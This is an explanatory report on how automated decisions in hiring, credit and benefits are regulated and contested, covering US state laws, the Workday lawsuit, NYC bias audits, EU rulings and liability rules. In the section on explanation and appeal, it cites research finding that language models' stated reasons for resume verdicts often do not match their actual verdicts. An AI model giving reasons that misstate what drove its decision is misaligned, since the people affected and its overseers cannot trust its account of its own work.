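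From January 2027, Californians may have more options under state privacy regulations that apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. The regulations give people notice of automated decisions on matters such as hiring, pay and dismissal, and in some cases the right to opt out of them. A business can avoid some of the opt-out duties by offering an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. But the regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they would cover this worker only if her manager did little or no real review.

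### The threats to the American rules

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't enforce it yet. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April the court approved both sides' request to pause enforcement, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to request an injunction, probably until 17 December 2026, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

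Lawyers describe the order differently, and the difference could matter a great deal to the warehouse worker. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes a delay, after which the attorney general can enforce the law. Legal 500 says the order bars enforcement over any violation that occurs during the pause. If Legal 500 is right, the attorney general might never be able to act against a company that refused her a review in February 2027, even if xAI lost.

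In its published objection, the Justice Department opposed the 2024 Act's exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. SB 26-189 has no such exemption, so xAI and the government may need new arguments. The law remains valid in the meantime, and ignoring it would be risky for companies.

The larger threat is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute did this for AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding, but an order can't repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's may conflict with federal consumer protection law. The statement was still a proposal in mid-October. The Electronic Privacy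 Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the commission has no power to override states in this way.

Congress could do so, but the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave these laws largely intact. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, which include most of what California and Colorado require. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

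In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Dismissing a slow worker is usually lawful in the United States, so a statute with that wording could threaten SB 947, though the incoming Congress seems unlikely to pass one.

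### Lighter or stricter rules?

Businesses and some state officials argue that these laws impose too great a burden for what they achieve. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the 2024 Act "really problematic" in Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025) and warned that it could push companies elsewhere, although he has also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology industry association, wants one national standard. He argued at a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that conflicting state requirements are hardest on small businesses, and that some services may leave states where complying is too hard.

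Concern about unfocused notices has already changed the law in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because of its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). SB 947 requires a notice only after a dismissal or disciplinary decision that relied primarily on an automated system. This seems a reasonable trade, since people who get a notice for every trivial use of software may well stop reading them.

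Research on human review gives another reason for caution. If reviewers add more errors than they correct, requiring a person to check every decision could leave more people wrongly refused a benefit or a loan. Legislators could instead require organisations to measure their error rates and reserve human review for people who ask for it. But the research supports changing the duties more than reducing them, and Colorado dropped its main testing duties without requiring human review of every decision in their place.

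Supporters of stricter rules object to what the compromises removed. EPIC said that Colorado's rewrite took out "many important safety and testing requirements". The Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, criticised the state for again delaying protection from already documented harms. At the panel Keith reported on, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted that a national law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

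The strongest argument for stricter rules is that notice-based laws leave it to the worker to act. A newly dismissed worker must read the notice, suspect the scanner, request her data and ask for a review, all while looking for another job. Many people in her position won't, just as many people wrongly accused of fraud or debt by automated systems never appealed. Requiring employers to test the system or check the scanner before dismissing anyone would also protect those who don't ask for a review. This would cost the employer more, but the employer also saves money by using the score.

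Colorado will produce some evidence on whether its lighter approach works. In January 2028 and January 2029, the attorney general must report how many cases he has brought, how many companies he gave time to fix a violation, and how many failed to fix it. The reporting duty and the companies' 60-day grace period both expire at the start of 2030.

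## Which accountability mechanisms work in practice?

Appeals have the best record of changing decisions, but only for the minority of people who bring them. Bias audits, impact assessments and public registers have produced some useful documents but little evidence of better decisions. Lawsuits can force an organisation to disclose its records and pay compensation, but they take years. The organisation that made a decision usually holds most of the evidence about it, so how well these mechanisms work depends heavily on who has to pay to obtain that evidence.

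### Explanation and appeal

Suppose a bank lends only to people who score at least 500, and it refuses a woman a loan because she scores 470. Its model, much simpler than a real one, starts everyone at 440 points and adjusts the score for four facts about the applicant.

| Fact | Her details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £28,000 | +140 (5 per £1,000) |
| Existing debt | £9,000 | −90 (10 per £1,000) |
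| Time at her address | 1 year | +20 (20 per year) |
| Neighbourhood | Many missed payments | −40 |

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed £6,000 instead of £9,000. This explanation is short and doesn't reveal the bank's formula. The applicant learns what to aim for if she reapplies, and if she really does owe only £6,000, she has found a mistake and has grounds for an appeal.

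But the bank could just as truthfully have said that she needed to earn £34,000, or that, with the same income and debt, she would have scored 510 in a neighbourhood without the deduction. Neighbourhood can stand in for ethnicity, so the last explanation is the most likely to lead to a discrimination claim. The bank therefore has an obvious reason to talk about her debt instead, which would be truthful but could leave out the cause that matters most to her if she challenges the decision.

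If the bank uses a language model, the explanation may not be true. Roy and colleagues found that models' verdicts on resumes often didn't match the reasons they gave. A better way to learn what affects a decision is to change one fact, run the model many times on each version and compare the results. If it approves the applicant in 2 runs out of 20 with £9,000 of debt and in 17 out of 20 with £6,000, debt matters, regardless of the written reasons. The test doesn't show why debt matters so much, or whether some other fact matters more.

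#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority and won the right to an explanation, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

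In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation given to a customer must enable her to understand and challenge the automated credit decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a CDBF commentary on the ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Sending her the algorithm wouldn't be enough, since few customers could understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

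A company can't withhold information just because it considers it a trade secret. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* explains that the company must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This rules out the answer SCHUFA gave the German borrower, but it also gives regulators more work.

The Dutch data protection authority has since tried to turn the right into practical instructions. It published draft guidelines on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*, 2026). The 31-page draft sets out how organisations must explain automated decisions to the people affected, and the authority took comments until 26 May (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026). The draft's examples range from online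 car hire to loans.

Any such guidance would be hard to apply to opaque language models, because a lender can't describe principles it doesn't know. A strict reading of the Court's ruling seems to bar that lender from using the model for any automated refusals. A more lenient reading would accept the results of repeated tests like the one on debt. The ruling was about a credit score, so it's uncertain which reading applies to language models.

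#### How often people appeal and win

The best figures on appeals are the US inspector general's for nursing facilities, where patients contested 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals. At those rates, patients overturned 171 of every 1,000 refusals and did not contest 820. If a quarter of those 820 were wrong, more mistakes went unchallenged (205) than were corrected. Appeals can still work very well for the people who file them, but the agency may keep making the same mistakes, as happened in Michigan.

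An organisation can also avoid many challenges. The right that CK relied on covers only solely automated decisions, so it may not apply if a manager exercises some real judgement in the case. The organisation can make appeals slow, which works especially well against people who are ill or need the money now. It can also rely on most people giving up, since hardly anyone would take a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year as far as the EU's highest court, as CK did.

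### Bias audits

Auditors look for patterns that no single applicant could see. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates.

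The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78.

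Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. City guidance says employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

For tools that score people, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.43.

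#### What the audits found

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

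A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious discrimination against women or none.

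Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The test is extreme because it assigns all the missing applicants to one group at a time. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits couldn't have detected discrimination. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor used randomly generated scores. Auditors who use real data may pool it from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around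 it.

#### Who complies, and who checks

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents they had to post if the law covered them. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether that is the case. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

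Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that companies can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The British traffic-light case suggests that a company may sincerely believe its managers play that role and be wrong.

Not knowing whether a disparity exists can also be cheaper than publishing one. A continuing violation costs about $547,500 a year at the top rate of $1,500 a day, while a published disparity could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

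New York City hasn't checked compliance with its AI hiring law very hard. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's audit of the enforcement agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

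The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can win large settlements when it pursues a case. In September 2026 it won $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash in a settlement over workers' pay. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency is setting up a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Local Law 144 may therefore have more effect in the next few years than it has so far.

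Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. Whether applicants gained is unclear, since the recruiters who took over may be just as biased, and nobody has to audit them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.

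### Impact assessments and public registers

Audits usually examine a tool already in use. An impact assessment is supposed to find problems earlier, while an agency can still change its plans. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, requires federal bodies to complete one before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people.

Officials fill in a questionnaire about matters such as the system's effect on people's rights and whether the harm is reversible. The answers produce a risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, which places the system in one of four levels. The requirements get stricter at each level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The agency must publish the completed assessment.

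A benefits tool that scores 54% falls in level III (51% to 75%). If the agency's safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool's risk score drops by 15%, to about 46% (54 × 0.85). That puts it in level II, where software may decide alone. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the officials who want the tool also supply the answers, and a few optimistic ones can remove the need for a human decision. For example, someone filling in the form for a scheme like Robodebt might have called the debts reversible because people could appeal.

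Public registers have a similar weakness, because they list what agencies choose to report. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. A state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, August 2026). The city's technology office replied that its March list contained a record number, which may reflect better reporting or just more tools. A register's length doesn't show how complete it is unless somebody searches for tools that are missing from it.

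Officials can also leave things out of a register by mistake. An agency that misjudges how much it has delegated, as many of the employers the ICO contacted did, would file an inaccurate entry. US federal agencies have even more freedom, because they decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact.

Amsterdam both assessed and registered Smart Check, but only the pilot exposed its bias. The register entry didn't include the algorithm or its results, so outsiders couldn't have used it alone to check the city's account.

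An assessment done once can also go out of date, as Smart Check's bias correction did. *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to the senate, discusses the government's commitment to carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of its AI systems. Repeating the assessments is probably the most valuable part, provided someone with the power to stop a system has to read the results.

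### Liability

Unlike a register, a court can order the disclosure of private records and payment to the person harmed. The most important test of this in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley brought the case in California in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. Workday, which sells the software to the employers who do the hiring, denies this.

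American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as the plaintiff Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* reports that the court also said employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party.

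Before the hearing, the judge asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*). She was evidently worried that no one would be, since an employer might not know about the filter and a vendor could say that it hadn't rejected anyone. Treating the vendor as an agent makes the company that built the filter answerable for it.

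The judge in the Workday lawsuit dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A practice has a disparate impact when it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Such claims suit cases about software, where intent is hard to show.

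Workday has lost most of the preliminary arguments since then. In June 2026 the judge largely refused to dismiss new claims under California law (Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*). Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that people who live and applied for jobs outside California could proceed with their claims because they allege that the scoring and rejections originated in Workday's Californian operations. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

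#### Suing together or alone

The judge must next decide whether applicants can sue as a group. They asked for class status in September, arguing that cost and complexity made individual suits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hold a hearing on class status in March, according to Boursorama's translated Reuters report, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*.

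The applicants say that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Workday says the applicants can't show that the tools affected all of them in the same way. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that links to the filings, reports that Workday also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

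If Workday wins this point, the agent theory would survive, but few people could afford to use it. Each applicant would have to find out whether an employer had switched on a feature, how it had scored her, and whether anyone had relied on the score. She would then need a statistician to show that the tool disadvantaged people like her. The more settings a vendor offered, the safer it would be from group claims, even if most customers kept the defaults.

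Claims are much easier to prove when the software discriminates through an explicit rule, which is itself evidence, than when the disparity is spread over thousands of scores. Wright and colleagues mention the first algorithmic hiring case that the US employment regulator settled, in 2023, in which the software had automatically rejected all applicants over an age limit.

The regulator is now less likely to help with disparate-impact claims, the harder kind of case, because an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give them low priority. Some states have instead written protections into law. New York added disparate impact to its human rights law in December 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) adds that under Connecticut's new law an employer can't use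 the tool as a defense, though a court may consider the employer's bias testing.

But discrimination law doesn't cover every mistake. If the applicant who took the personality assessment got a low score because of a random error, and such errors were equally common in every group, she would have no claim under these laws.

#### What European liability law leaves out

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system had harmed them. Suppose a developer's instructions say not to use its credit model on self-employed people, and a bank does so anyway and refuses a self-employed woman. She might be able to prove that the bank ignored the instructions, but not that this caused the refusal, because that happened inside the model. The proposal would have let a court presume the link if it was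 reasonably likely, unless the bank disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

She would still have had to prove the bank's fault and her loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so claims like hers depend on national rules of proof.

The revised Product Liability Directive became law, but it helps her little. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it took care. A claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but courts can order disclosure. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, courts must also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

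These rules don't cover the refused borrower's kind of loss, though they would be very useful to her if they did. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A lost loan or salary isn't on the list, and neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself. A patient might have a claim if defective software led to a refusal of treatment and his health got worse. So might someone who was diagnosed with depression after a false debt notice. Both would normally claim against the software's maker, not the insurer or agency that relied on it.

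A European who loses only money or an opportunity has to rely on other laws. The GDPR allows compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. EU equality law requires an employer to disprove discrimination, but only after the applicant has found and presented facts that suggest it.

### Who pays for the proof

| Mechanism | Who produces the evidence | What is left to the person affected |
|---|---|---|
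| Explanation and appeal | The organisation explains its decision | Spotting the mistake and contesting it, usually without help |
| Bias audit (Local Law 144) | The employer hires the auditor | Finding the audit, or complaining that there isn't one |
| Impact assessment or register | The public body fills in the form | Usually nothing, but she gets no remedy either |
| Liability | The claimant, with documents the court orders the other side to disclose | Finding a lawyer, and often an expert, before knowing what the documents contain |

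An organisation that pays for the evidence also has a lot of influence over it. The bank chooses which counterfactual to mention, the employer chooses the auditor, and officials who want to use a tool score its risks themselves. When the claimant pays, the examination is much more thorough, but it may cost far more than the job or loan is worth to her. Class actions spread that cost over many people, which is why the March hearing in Derek Mobley's case matters so much to other applicants.

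A public inspector can take on this work instead. New York's Comptroller found 17 potential problems where the city had found one, by reading the same documents properly. But an inspector who sees only what employers post can't find the employers who wrongly decided they had nothing to post. To find them, the inspector would need the power to ask any employer which tools it uses and to look at its records.
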